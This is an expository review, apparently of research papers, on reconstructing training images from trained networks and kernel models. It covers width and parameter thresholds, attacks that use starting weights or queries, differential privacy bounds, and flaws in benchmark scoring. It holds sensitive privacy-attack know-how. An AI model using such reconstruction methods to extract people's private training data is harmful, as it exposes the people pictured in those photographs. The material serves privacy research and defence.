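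The proof uses a function that is positive near one training image, xⱼ, and zero at distances of Δ or more from it. If two weighted sets of images give the same θ* in a wide enough model, they must also give nearly the same weighted total of any such function's values. For the training images, this total is αⱼ, because no other training image lies within Δ of xⱼ. If no candidate lay within Δ of xⱼ either, the candidates' total would be zero, which is impossible unless αⱼ is tiny. The theorem therefore assumes that every coefficient has size at least c. Loo and colleagues had earlier proved exact recovery for infinitely wide networks, and Tansley and colleagues adapt their approach to finite width.

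The theorem requires a width proportional to d(S/c)⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where S is the sum of the absolute values of the true and recovered coefficients. Since each of the n true coefficients is at least c, S/c is at least n, and the required width grows at least as fast as dn⁴. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, this means more than ten trillion neurons, compared with dn = 307,200. Because S includes the recovered coefficients, excluding a false solution with very large coefficients would require an even wider model. The theorem establishes that a finite width is enough, but it does not support dn as the threshold. It also does not establish whether gradient descent can find an exact solution.

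### Data in a subspace

Tansley and colleagues also prove that if the training images lie in an r-dimensional subspace that the attacker knows, r replaces d in the required width. Because the random weights have the same distribution in every direction, a neuron with d random weights behaves like one with r random weights within the subspace. The attacker therefore faces the same problem with images of dimension r instead of d.

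In practice, the attacker has to find the subspace first. When an ordinary network is trained without weight decay, the first layer's weights change only by weighted sums of training images, so an attacker who knows those weights before and after training can work out the subspace from the difference.

Tansley and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial data points with 60 values each, all in a 30-dimensional subspace. The change in the first layer revealed the 30 dimensions, and the attack then needed only about half the width it needed without the subspace. This matches the drop in unknowns from dn = 6,000 to rn = 3,000. However, the test covered only one combination of r and d, and it used a trained ReLU network, which the theorem doesn't cover.

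Any n images span at most n dimensions, even though photographs in general don't lie exactly in a small subspace. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, the subspace dimension r is therefore at most 100, and each image is a combination of at most 100 basis images. An attacker who knows the basis has only n² = 10,000 unknowns to find instead of 307,200. If the threshold fell to n² weights, the attacker could reconstruct about 175 images from a last layer with 30,720 weights, instead of 10.

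Even so, the network would need to hold just as much information about the images. Specifying an n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes n(d − n) numbers, which is 297,200 for 100 CIFAR-10 images. Adding the 10,000 unknowns within the subspace brings the total back to dn, or 307,200. The attacker has taken most of this information from the first layer. In a true random features model, the first layer never changes, so it can't reveal the subspace, and the threshold stays at dn. The artificial data are different because all the points lie in one 30-dimensional subspace, which takes only 900 numbers to specify, however many points there are.

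The subspace also grows with the training set. Until n reaches d, doubling the number of training images also doubles the number of basis pictures needed for each one, so reconstruction requires four times as many equations from the last layer.

Tansley and colleagues tried the method on networks with two, three and five layers, trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images. With the subspace from the first layer and equations from the last, it was about as accurate as attacks that used equations from every layer, and much faster. Using equations from every layer seemed to help in networks of moderate width, but in the widest ones the last layer alone gave better results. Extra weights can't reduce the information available to an attacker, so something else must have limited the attacks that used every layer there, perhaps a harder search or less accurate equations for the other layers.

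### Why small classifiers decline gradually

Reconstruction from the small classifiers starts to fail at far fewer training images than this threshold. For the widest network in Buzaglo and colleagues' grid, p/d is about 1,326 images, but with the logistic loss the share recovered had already fallen to 40 percent at 100 images. That network had about 13 parameters per unknown, whereas all 100 images were reconstructed from the random features model with 10 parameters per unknown.

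That comparison suggests that something other than a shortage of weights limits reconstruction from the classifier at 100 images. Unlike the random features model, the classifier satisfies its equation only approximately, and its weights depend mainly on the margin images, the only ones Haim and colleagues expect to recover.

The first layers also differ. Refael and colleagues construct distant false training sets using directions in which changes to the input don't affect the output of the classifier's first layer. A random first layer has weights in every direction, so a change in any direction alters the features, and the construction fails.

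*On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) describes the effects of network size and training set size as gradual. More neurons improve the reconstruction by giving the attack more features to match, while more training points make the task more complex. The paper cites Buzaglo and colleagues' grid as an example of both effects.

The threshold is also less sharp than it looks in the plots, where p is on a logarithmic scale from about ten to more than a million. The error starts to fall at around p = dn, but the clean photographs come from p = 10dn, which for a fixed model is a tenfold range of training set sizes. In the grid, the share of images recovered from the widest logistic network falls from 52 percent to 9.8 percent over a tenfold increase, from 50 to 500 training images. Reconstruction from the random features model may therefore decline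 over a similar range, but starting from a much larger training set relative to its number of trained weights.

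## How the number recovered depends on what is already known

Haim and colleagues assumed that the attacker has only the final weights. An attacker who also has the weights from before training, or nearly all of the training images, may recover images that their method would miss. Excluding lucky matches and good guesses, the number of images that one attack recovers is therefore a lower bound on the number stored in the weights, which may also hold images that the attack misses.

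### Adding the starting weights

*Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack for someone who knows both the starting and the final weights. Knowing the starting weights is realistic when the owner fine-tunes a public network, because anyone can download that network. Because the starting weights existed before the owner's training run, they can't reveal the owner's images by themselves.

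The attack relies on a property of very wide networks, which have so many weights that each one needs to change only slightly to fit the labels. If θ₀ is the list of starting weights, the output for an image x is then approximately

Φ(θ₀; x) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇Φ(θ₀; x),

which is linear in θ. The gradients stay nearly the same throughout training, and gradient descent only adds multiples of them to the weights, so

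θ − θ₀ = Σᵢ αᵢ ∇Φ(θ₀; xᵢ).

This is the equation of the random features model, with gradients in place of features. For the squared error, a coefficient αᵢ is zero only if a model trained on the other images already predicts the label of image i exactly, which almost never happens. So the equation includes every training image, not just those on the margin. It also holds if the owner stops training early, but with different coefficients.

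Loo and colleagues prove that this attack recovers the whole training set in the limit of infinite width, provided that all the images, treated as vectors, have the same length. In that limit, the mismatch between the two sides of the equation becomes a distance between two weighted collections of images, which is zero only if the collections are identical. The theorem sets no upper limit on n, as expected for a network with unlimited weights.

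### How many images a given width allows

To test finite networks, Loo and colleagues trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 neurons on 20 to 500 images. The images were either handwritten digits, classified as odd or even, or CIFAR-10 photographs, classified as animals or vehicles. They paired each training image with a different candidate reconstruction and ranked the pairs by squared pixel distance, closest first.

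Smaller training sets were easier to reconstruct at every network width. At each width, reconstruction quality dropped sharply after a certain number of images, and that number almost always rose with width. With 200 digits and 1,024 neurons per layer, the drop came after about 80 images. Each digit has 784 pixels, so that network has about 12 parameters per unknown pixel, and a shortage of equations is unlikely to be why the other 120 were lost.

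A more likely reason is that the gradients change during training, which makes the equation inaccurate. Loo and colleagues measured this change by comparing the dot products between the training images' gradients before and after training. Reconstructions were worse when these dot products had changed more, and the changes were larger in narrow networks and with large training sets. When the researchers trained a linearised version of each network, in which the gradients can't change, they recovered more images at the same width. So part of the decline with n in this attack comes from the equation becoming less accurate. Width still mattered in the linearised networks, so this isn't the whole explanation.

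The gradients also changed less in ten-class networks than in two-class ones, and the reconstructions from ten-class networks were better. The smaller change in gradients is an alternative to the margin explanation for why networks with more classes yield more images.

Stopping training early generally improved the reconstructions, even when the network's outputs still missed their targets of ±1 by about 0.45. Loo and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradients have less time to change and the images' coefficients are more equal early on. Later, a few images with large coefficients can dominate. An image's coefficient is proportional to the network's error on it, added up over training. Images that the network is slow to fit therefore have the largest coefficients, and they were also the easiest to reconstruct.

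Whether an image can be recovered also depends on the other images in the training set. Loo and colleagues trained a network on 900 CIFAR-10 images, removed the 20 that were easiest to reconstruct, trained a new network on the rest, and repeated this until few were left. Images that had been hard to reconstruct became easy once the others were removed. The researchers made the network narrower as the training set shrank, from 1,650 neurons per layer to 245, but the number of parameters per unknown still rose from about 3 to 13, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer competing images from that of having more parameters per unknown.

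### A better method with the same knowledge

*Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the starting and final weights, but doesn't assume that the gradients stay the same. The attack starts with noise images, trains a copy of the network on them from the known starting weights, and compares the copy's final weights with the real ones. It then adjusts the images to bring the two sets of weights closer and repeats the process. This accounts for every step of training, but requires running the training again for each adjustment.

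The simulation reached an average SSIM of 0.34 on a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 100 images, while the method of Loo and colleagues reached 0.14. Both attacks used the same weights, so the difference must come from the attacks themselves. The simulation also rewards smooth pictures, which may account for some of the gain.

The simulation also recovered most of the training images from a ResNet, a type of deep network on which the earlier methods had failed. In one test, the ResNet had trained on 60 images. The attacker didn't need to know the learning rate or batch size, because they could tell which settings were suitable after a few dozen steps of the search.

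### One missing image

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes give the attacker far more knowledge. Their attacker knows the starting weights, the training procedure and every training image except one. Few real attackers would know this much, but a defence that works against this attacker also works against weaker ones.

The attacker takes a separate pool of similar images and trains thousands of practice networks, each on the known images plus one from the pool. This gives thousands of examples of how the extra image affects the final weights. The attacker then trains another network, the reconstructor, to output the extra image when given a practice network's weights. Finally, they give the reconstructor the real network's weights.

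Balle and colleagues tried to reconstruct 1,000 missing images for each of two datasets. They compared the reconstructions' average squared pixel error with that of the most similar picture the attacker already had. For CIFAR-10, the error was 0.0049 for the reconstructions and 0.0291 for the most similar picture. For handwritten digits, the errors were 0.0089 and 0.0232. The CIFAR-10 networks had about 55,000 parameters and had trained on 5,000 other images.

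Training set size made almost no difference to the error. With 50,000 known CIFAR-10 images instead of 5,000, the error was 0.0039, although the pool of extra images also changed, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100. For digits, the error was 0.0094 with 1,000 known images and 0.0089 with 10,000. In another series, with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 digits, the error rose slightly as the set grew.

### Why the other images don't get in the way

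The ratio of equations to unknown pixel values explains this, since each parameter supplies one equation. A network with 55,000 parameters would have about 0.0004 parameters per unknown pixel value if all 50,001 images were unknown. With only one image unknown, it has about 18, however many images the attacker already knows.

Logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per pixel and a constant, shows how the known images drop out. When training has reached the exact minimum of the loss, the weights satisfy

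Σᵢ (g(xᵢ · θ) − yᵢ) xᵢ + λθ = 0,

where g turns the output into a probability, yᵢ is 0 or 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The attacker can compute every term except the one for the missing image, which leaves that image multiplied by an unknown number. Each image's list of values also includes a 1, to go with the constant, so the attacker divides by whatever stands in that place and has the image exactly.

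An attack that can recover any one of 50,000 training images when the other 49,999 are known shows that the weights hold enough information for about one image, given the others, not that they store all 50,000. Similarly, someone who knows the sum of 1,000 numbers and 999 of the numbers can work out the missing one, whichever one it is, even though the sum is only a single number.

The smallest network that Balle and colleagues attacked had one hidden neuron and 805 parameters, and had trained on 10,000 digits besides the missing one. The error in the reconstructed digit was 0.0079, slightly lower than for a network with ten neurons. A digit has 784 pixel values, so 805 parameters are just about enough to hold one digit but could not hold 10,000. Balle and colleagues expect recovering several missing images at once to be substantially harder, and note that for models such as logistic regression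 there would be more unknowns than equations.

### Without the starting weights

The attack failed when the attacker didn't know the starting weights. The error rose to 0.0695 for digits and 0.0931 for CIFAR-10, much higher than the error from guessing the most similar picture the attacker already had. Using five million practice networks for the digits, with 500 different sets of starting weights for each extra image, didn't help.

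Balle and colleagues suspect that no method would work in this situation. They trained 1,000 networks with a particular digit in the training set and 1,000 without it, then compared the networks' losses on that digit. When all the networks had the same starting weights, the two groups of losses did not overlap. When the starting weights varied, the groups overlapped almost entirely, so the loss was of very little use for telling whether the digit had been in the training set. It might still be possible to tell from other properties of the weights.

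Images that an attacker can recover only with the network's random starting weights complicate the idea of a lower bound. The starting weights act somewhat like the key to an encrypted message, which contains nothing of the message but may be needed to read it. These images are stored in the final weights in the way a message is stored in encrypted text, and they may be safe if the owner has deleted the starting weights. However, Haim and colleagues recovered images without any starting weights, from networks whose first layer had started very close to zero.

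### The limit from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The network's owner adds random noise during training, so replacing one training image changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy.

Let κ be the attacker's chance of producing a good enough reconstruction of a training image without seeing the network. Balle and colleagues prove that if the network was trained with ε-differential privacy, seeing it can raise this chance to at most κe^ε, even if the attacker knows all the other training images. The bound doesn't involve the size of the training set.

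Since κ is tiny when the attacker knows little about the picture, even a large ε can prevent reconstruction. Suppose the attacker knows only that the image is a point in a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and wants to get within 0.5 of it. Then κ is 0.5 to the power of 3,072, or about e^(−2,129). With ε = 1,000, the chance of success is still at most e^(−1,129). An ε that large would be useless against membership inference, where the attacker chooses between only two possibilities. Real photographs are much easier to guess than random points in a ball, so the protection in practice is weaker than in this example. In the experiments, noise with a large ε stopped the attack with very little loss of accuracy.

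### A model that contains its training set

Balle and colleagues' attack also worked when the attacker had only the network's outputs on 500 chosen pictures, though the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0049 to 0.0198. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, by Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, studies attackers who can request unlimited outputs but know none of the training images and never see the weights.

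Their targets are kernel methods, whose predictions have the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

The kernel k is a fixed formula for the similarity of two images. The Laplace kernel, for example, is e^(−γ‖x − x′‖), which is 1 for identical images and falls towards zero as the distance between the images grows. The model's formula contains all n training images and their coefficients, so it gets longer as n grows, and there is no fixed limit on how many images it can hold. If an attack recovers only some of the images, the others are still in the model.

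The attacker collects the model's outputs at m query points and searches for n candidate images, with coefficients, that reproduce those outputs. Barzilai and colleagues prove that if n is at least the number of training images and m is greater than n(d + 2), any exact solution contains every training image, with probability 1 over the random choice of query points. The theorem covers common kernels, including the Laplace kernel, and assumes that no training image has a coefficient of zero.

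The bound again comes from counting equations, with n(d + 1) unknowns and one equation per output. The extra n queries allow for points where the kernel isn't smooth, such as the sharp peak of the Laplace kernel at x = x′. Two different sets of images also can't produce the same outputs everywhere. If they did, the difference between the two models would be a weighted sum of kernel functions that is zero everywhere, which for these kernels requires every weight to be zero.

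The number of weights in a fixed-size network limits the number of useful equations, because the weights determine every output. If the model is a kernel model instead, the attacker can compensate for a larger training set by making proportionally more queries.

### Nine attacks at 500 images

Barzilai and colleagues attacked kernel models trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 500,000 queries per model. This is fewer than the 1.5 million the theorem requires, but each query returned ten outputs, one per class. They also ran earlier attacks on neural networks for comparison. They counted a training image as reconstructed only if it and a candidate were each other's nearest match. The table includes only those that also had an SSIM above 0.4, but the median is over all 500 training images.

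| Model | Attacker's access | Good reconstructions | Share | Median SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network (attack of Haim and colleagues) | Final weights | 10 | 2.0% | 0.33 |
| Neural network, width 1,024 (Loo and colleagues) | Starting and final weights | 2 | 0.4% | 0.15 |
| Neural network, width 4,096 (Loo and colleagues) | Starting and final weights | 472 | 94.4% | 0.68 |
| Gaussian kernel, approximated with 400,000 random features (Loo and colleagues) | Weights | 214 | 42.8% | 0.38 |
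| Gaussian kernel | Queries | 311 | 62.2% | 0.54 |
| Laplace kernel | Queries | 385 | 77.0% | 0.69 |
| Laplace kernel, 700 candidates | Queries | 483 | 96.6% | 0.86 |
| Cubic polynomial kernel | Queries | 121 | 24.2% | 0.34 |
| Neural tangent kernel | Queries | 23 | 4.6% | 0.24 |

Barzilai and colleagues warn that the settings are too different for a fair ranking. The number recovered also depends heavily on the counting rule. In the first row, more than a quarter of the training images had a candidate with an SSIM above 0.4, but only ten formed a mutual pair, so many images must have shared the same candidates.

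The models in the kernel rows all contain the same 500 images, but the number recovered ranges from 23 to 483. With the Laplace kernel, 500 candidates gave 385 good reconstructions, 600 gave 456 and 700 gave 483. An exact solution exists with 500 candidates, so the search with 500 must have failed to find it, and the extra candidates made the search easier.

Reconstruction quality also depends on γ in the Laplace kernel, and was best at intermediate values. If γ is very large, the model's output is close to zero except right next to a training image, so ordinary queries reveal almost nothing, although the formula still contains every image. If γ is very small, all images look equally similar.

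Knowing what the pictures generally look like also helped the attacker. For 500 face photographs, the share of good reconstructions from the Laplace kernel rose from 57 to 79 percent when the attacker searched only among pictures that a pretrained image decoder could produce. The images in the second test had twice the resolution, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable.

None of these experiments varied n, except for one test of a different question that used 100 images. Varying n in a kernel model would provide a good control for the experiments on small classifiers. If researchers increased n and the number of queries together, any decline in the share of images recovered would have to come from the difficulty of extracting the images. They could then see how much of the decline in neural networks has the same shape.

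### Storage or reading out

The wide network in the table is the best evidence that the low counts from final weights alone are not a general limit on storage. It has about 19 parameters per unknown, and an attack that also used the starting weights recovered 94 percent of its 500 images. The widest classifiers of Buzaglo and colleagues had more parameters per unknown (26.5 at n = 50), but the final weights alone yielded only 52 to 68 percent of the images, even under a more lenient counting rule. A network can therefore hold hundreds of recognisable images that an attacker with the starting weights can recover.

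The classifiers of Buzaglo and colleagues may not have stored the images that couldn't be reconstructed from them. The wide network's attacker knew more, but that network was also trained differently, and its width kept it close to the linear regime. The attacker recovered almost nothing from the narrower network in the table, which had 2.7 parameters per unknown, despite knowing its starting weights. None of these papers ran both kinds of attack on the same weights at several values of n, a comparison that would show how much of the decline is due to the missing knowledge.

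The experiments with one missing image suggest a different reason for the decline. An image's effect on the weights doesn't fade as the training set grows, at least up to 50,000 images, but it overlaps with the effects of all the others. If there are far more unknowns than weights, no search can separate these effects without further knowledge. This limits how much the weights can store, even though someone who had all but one of the images could recover that one.

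Levi (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, proves that a sufficiently reliable test of whether a point was in the training set can be turned into a reconstruction attack, whatever the learning algorithm. If the test identifies a share q of the n training points, the attack recovers a number proportional to nq on average, and with high probability it outputs only training points. So if such a test kept identifying the same share of images as n grew, the number that someone could reconstruct in principle would grow in proportion to n.

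The test needs a very low rate of false alarms, which must shrink in proportion to 1/n² as the number of training images, n, grows. Going from 500 images to 5,000 would require a rate a hundred times lower. The general attack also has to test every possible data point, but Levi gives an efficient version for certain convex learning problems, in which the attack can instead search a manageable number of categories of data.

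## A benchmark on standard image classifiers, and the problem of chance matches

Most of the experiments so far used small or specially prepared networks and at most 500 training images. Wen and colleagues ran ten attacks on standard image classifiers trained on up to 20,000 images. As the training set grew, most attacks matched a smaller share of it, but the average similarity between the pictures they produced and the nearest training images often rose. Both trends could be largely due to how the benchmark scores the pictures.

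### Ten attacks and six sizes

The main test uses CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Wen and colleagues chose 1,000 people and built six training sets of 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 photographs, with the same number of each person. Each set contains all the smaller ones. They trained three common convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2) to identify the person in each photograph. They also used five classes from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 to 20,000 images.

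Seven of the attacks don't target any particular training image. MI-Face is ordinary model inversion. DeepDream adds a penalty for unnatural-looking images, and DeepInversion also uses statistics about the training data that many networks store in their normalisation layers. Revealer, KEDMI and PLGMI search only among images that a generator trained on other faces can produce. Inv-Alignment trains a second network to turn the classifier's outputs back into images.

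The eighth attack, the method of Haim and colleagues, doesn't work on the three standard architectures, so Wen and colleagues built a separate network of linear layers for it. The other two attacks try to recover 100 images that the owner uses to update an existing network, so the number of target images doesn't depend on the size of the original training set.

### As many pictures as training images

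Wen and colleagues require each attack to output exactly as many pictures as there are training images. Without a limit, an attacker could output every possible picture, which would include the whole training set and reveal nothing. When they scored between 5,000 and 40,000 DeepInversion pictures against the same 20,000 photographs, coverage rose with the number of pictures, but quality hardly changed.

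Their dataset-level score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It runs both sets of images through InceptionV3, a network trained to recognise objects, and compares the averages μ and ν of the resulting features and their covariance matrices A and B:

FID = ‖μ − ν‖² + tr(A + B − 2(AB)^(1/2)).

A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike overall. New photographs of similar faces could get a low FID without matching any training image.

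The sample-level score is the average similarity between each picture and the nearest training image of the same class. It is computed separately with SSIM, squared error, and PSNR, a logarithmic version of squared error measured in decibels. Coverage is the share of training images that are the nearest match of at least one picture. It is low if the pictures all resemble the same few images.

Coverage has no quality threshold. Even a picture of pure noise has a nearest training image, and that image counts as covered.

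### Results for faces

The table gives the average SSIM for the eight attacks on the full training set, with coverage in brackets. The classifier is VGG16, except in the last row.

| Attack | n = 1,000 | n = 2,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 15,000 | n = 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-Face | 0.014 (100%) | 0.019 (72.2%) | 0.028 (57.9%) | 0.024 (57.8%) | 0.024 (57.3%) | 0.023 (54.8%) |
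| DeepDream | 0.079 (100%) | 0.140 (57.7%) | 0.234 (26.4%) | 0.290 (14.4%) | 0.321 (9.0%) | 0.346 (6.8%) |
| DeepInversion | 0.100 (100%) | 0.110 (61.7%) | 0.118 (42.4%) | 0.140 (29.0%) | 0.150 (27.1%) | 0.153 (22.5%) |
| Revealer | 0.101 (100%) | 0.116 (66.8%) | 0.135 (50.5%) | 0.150 (44.1%) | 0.157 (40.5%) | 0.162 (38.3%) |
| KEDMI | 0.111 (100%) | 0.124 (57.3%) | 0.144 (32.6%) | 0.157 (24.3%) | 0.160 (21.1%) | 0.167 (18.9%) |
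| PLGMI | 0.110 (100%) | 0.132 (60.4%) | 0.136 (37.0%) | 0.149 (26.2%) | 0.154 (21.8%) | 0.161 (18.5%) |
| Inv-Alignment | 0.255 (100%) | 0.312 (51.5%) | 0.285 (22.6%) | 0.353 (13.1%) | 0.336 (9.5%) | 0.328 (7.9%) |
| Haim and colleagues | 0.039 (38.2%) | 0.040 (35.6%) | 0.043 (30.9%) | 0.044 (27.5%) | 0.045 (25.4%) | 0.047 (24.3%) |

Every average is below the 0.4 cut-off used for the small classifiers. The results for ResNet-18 are similar. Inv-Alignment's SSIM rises from 0.248 to 0.325, while its coverage falls to 7.4 percent.

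FID also tends to improve with n, falling from 128 to 85 for PLGMI on VGG16. Part of this improvement is probably an artefact, because FID tends to be too high when estimated from few images. It normally uses 2,048 InceptionV3 features, and 1,000 images are too few to determine their covariances.

### The memorisation score

Wen and colleagues compare these results with a memorisation score from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. For training image i in a training set S, the score is

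mem(i) = Pr[a network trained on S labels image i correctly] − Pr[a network trained on S without image i labels it correctly].

The probabilities are over the randomness in training. A score near 1 means the network gets the label right only if the image is in the training set. For VGG16 on CelebA, the average score over the first 1,000 training images falls from 1.000 at n = 1,000 to 0.981, 0.862, 0.539, 0.386 and 0.301 at n = 20,000.

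The starting value follows from the set-up, because with 1,000 photographs of 1,000 people, leaving out one photograph removes that person from the training set. The network then has no example of the right label, so the second probability is close to zero however little the network stores about the picture. At n = 20,000, leaving out one photograph still leaves 19 others of the same person. If the network labels all its training images correctly, a score of 0.301 means it would label a left-out photograph correctly about 70 percent of the time.

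The score therefore concerns labels, and its fall mostly reflects the network getting better at recognising new photographs. Feldman shows that the expected average score equals the expected gap in accuracy between training images and new ones. In his theory, networks have to memorise the labels of rare kinds of image, because when the training set has only one image of a kind, its label can't be predicted from the other images. A larger training set contains more examples of each kind, so fewer labels need memorising.

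*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the score can miss memorisation. If a training set has two nearly identical images, each gets a low score even if the network has memorised both, because either one is enough to predict the other's label.

Their own measure assigns a random label to every training image and trains an extra output layer to predict it from the network's internal features, while the rest of the network learns only the ordinary task. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on each image's random label correlated at only 0.08 with Feldman's score. With a small extra layer, accuracy fell as the training set grew, but a larger layer could predict the random labels of all 50,000 images. The features therefore still distinguished every image, and the decline came from the small layer. But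 distinguishing images requires much less information than reconstructing them, so this result doesn't show that the network stored the images.

### How similarity can rise by chance

A picture unrelated to any particular training image still resembles some of them more than others. The CelebA test scores a picture against one photograph of the person at n = 1,000 and against the closest of 20 at n = 20,000. The closest of 20 is usually a better match than a single photograph, even if the picture is no more accurate.

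The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a picture's SSIM with different photographs of the same person follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of two photographs is then on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. Starting from KEDMI's SSIM at n = 1,000, chance alone would give the following:

| n | Photographs per person | SSIM expected by chance | KEDMI's measured SSIM |
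| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.128 | 0.124 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.146 | 0.144 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 15,000 | 15 | 0.163 | 0.160 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The value of 0.03 was chosen to fit, and nobody has measured the real spread. But the close agreement means KEDMI's rising SSIM is not evidence of better reconstruction. The same value also predicts Revealer's scores to within 0.005.

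The two attacks on 100 update images provide a rough check, because their number of possible matches doesn't grow with n. For VGG16, one attack's SSIM goes from 0.203 to 0.187 and the other's from 0.031 to 0.040. For ResNet-18, both scores fall slightly. These attacks work differently from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive.

DeepDream's SSIM rises too steeply for this explanation alone. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, its average SSIM rises from 0.391 at n = 100 to 0.688 at n = 20,000, well above the 0.4 cut-off. Yet its coverage at n = 20,000 is 0.07 percent, which means that all 20,000 pictures have their nearest match among 14 training images. SSIM is close to 1 when two patches are both nearly flat and equally bright, so the pictures may score well because they are smooth and resemble a few plain photographs, such as an aeroplane against a clear sky.

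### Coverage with one photograph per person

Full coverage at n = 1,000 is automatic because the benchmark looks for matches within a class. Each person has one training photograph and one reconstruction, so the photograph is the nearest match whatever the reconstruction looks like. This is why seven of the eight attacks in the table start at 100 percent, including MI-Face, whose SSIM is 0.014.

For larger sets, a useful baseline is the coverage that uninformative pictures would get. Suppose there are k photographs of each person and an attack makes k pictures of each person. If all k pictures have the same nearest photograph, coverage is 1/k, or 50 percent for k = 2 and 5 percent for k = 20. If each picture's nearest photograph is random, the expected coverage is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, or 75 percent for k = 2 and 64 percent for k = 20.

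All seven attacks have coverage between these two values at every training-set size above 1,000. Inv-Alignment is close to the lower value. At n = 20,000 it covers 7.9 percent of the training set, or 1,578 photographs of 1,000 people, so it seems to produce little more than one distinct picture per person. MI-Face is closest to the upper value, and Wen and colleagues show that its pictures can look like random noise. High coverage can therefore mean either that an attack recovers many different training images or that its pictures match them by chance.

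Wen and colleagues think current attacks capture general features of the training set more than individual images, and they take the fall in coverage as support. That view may well be right, but coverage would also fall if the attacks captured nothing about the training set.

### Counting the matched images

Turning coverage into counts often reverses the trend. These are the results for ResNet-18 on handwritten digits, where the network's memorisation score falls from 0.045 to 0.008:

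| Attack | SSIM, n = 100 | SSIM, n = 20,000 | Images matched, n = 100 | Images matched, n = 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-Face | 0.036 | 0.063 | 59 (59%) | 7,172 (35.9%) |
| DeepDream | 0.025 | 0.095 | 10 (10%) | 232 (1.2%) |
| DeepInversion | 0.316 | 0.438 | 59 (59%) | 5,588 (27.9%) |
| Revealer | 0.379 | 0.463 | 51 (51%) | 5,326 (26.6%) |
| KEDMI | 0.434 | 0.549 | 50 (50%) | 3,952 (19.8%) |
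| PLGMI | 0.160 | 0.371 | 11 (11%) | 2,864 (14.3%) |
| Inv-Alignment | 0.040 | 0.087 | 10 (10%) | 14 (0.07%) |
| Haim and colleagues | 0.051 | 0.081 | 40 (40%) | 6,074 (30.4%) |

The number of matched images rises for every attack, while the share falls for all but PLGMI. Neither number measures successful reconstructions, because 20,000 random matches would cover about 12,600 different digit images.

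KEDMI's average SSIM is above 0.4 at both sizes, so its typical picture would count as a good reconstruction by the cut-off for the small classifiers. But handwritten examples of the same digit look much alike, so a well-drawn seven will resemble some seven in a large enough collection.

### The method of Haim and colleagues

The method of Haim and colleagues has an average SSIM of only 0.039 for 1,000 faces, but that average could include a few successes. If 20 of the 1,000 pictures had an SSIM of 0.5 and the rest had 0.03, the average would also be 0.039. Haim and colleagues count the best match for each training image and ignore the candidates that stay noise, whereas this benchmark averages over all of them. The benchmark also tests the method on training sets at least as large as the largest that Haim and colleagues tried.

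Its coverage doesn't start at 100 percent, probably because the original method handles only two classes. With two classes, each picture would have hundreds of possible matches even at n = 1,000.

The matches look accidental. The nearest matches to the 1,000 pictures are 382 different training images when measured by SSIM, but only 32 when measured by PSNR. A picture that clearly showed a particular face would usually have the same nearest match by either measure. For noise around a medium grey, the training image with the smallest squared error, and therefore the highest PSNR, is usually the one closest to plain grey, so a few low-contrast photographs get most of the matches.

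### An AI model as judge

Wen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose AI model, to judge the reconstructions. For each of 1,000 photographs that were in all six training sets, they chose one reconstruction from each training set size. GPT-4o then picked the one most like the original, and did this five times for each photograph. For Revealer, the winning reconstruction came from the smallest training set for 349 photographs and from the largest for 54. Random choice would give about 167 for each size. KEDMI and PLGMI gave similar results.

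This is the benchmark's best evidence that reconstruction quality declines as the training set grows, because the number of photographs to match stays fixed. Wen and colleagues broke their own rule by using the originals to choose the candidates, but that should have favoured the larger training sets, which offered more pictures to choose from.

The decline could occur even if the network stores no less about each photograph. At n = 1,000, the network has seen only one photograph of each person, so a typical picture of that person can only resemble that photograph, whereas at n = 20,000 it can combine features from 20. Wen and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that these attacks work at the level of classes.

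The trend also depends on the architecture. When PLGMI was used on Swin, a transformer network, training on 2,000 images gave the best reconstruction for 435 photographs, while training on 1,000 did so for only 101. With another transformer, training on 5,000 images gave the best reconstruction most often. Wen and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data before they learn the features of individual images.

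Some of the attacks do extract real information about the training data. When Wen and colleagues added a black square to the corner of some of 20,000 training photographs, the square appeared in the pictures produced by Revealer and DeepInversion. Because many photographs shared the square, its appearance is not evidence that the attacks recover individual photographs.

### Plausible pictures that were never in the training set

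*Training Data Reconstruction* shows that an attack targeting individual images can also produce false ones. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues started the method of Buzaglo and colleagues from carefully scaled random noise and obtained five similarly convincing pictures. Four were among the ten best matches to the training set. The fifth ranked 51st and didn't look like its nearest training image, but nobody could have told it apart from the other four without seeing the training set.

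The next search started from CIFAR-10 photographs that the network had never seen. Most of the resulting pictures were still those photographs, and only one training image appeared. An attacker who starts from realistic pictures can therefore get realistic results that reveal nothing about the training data.

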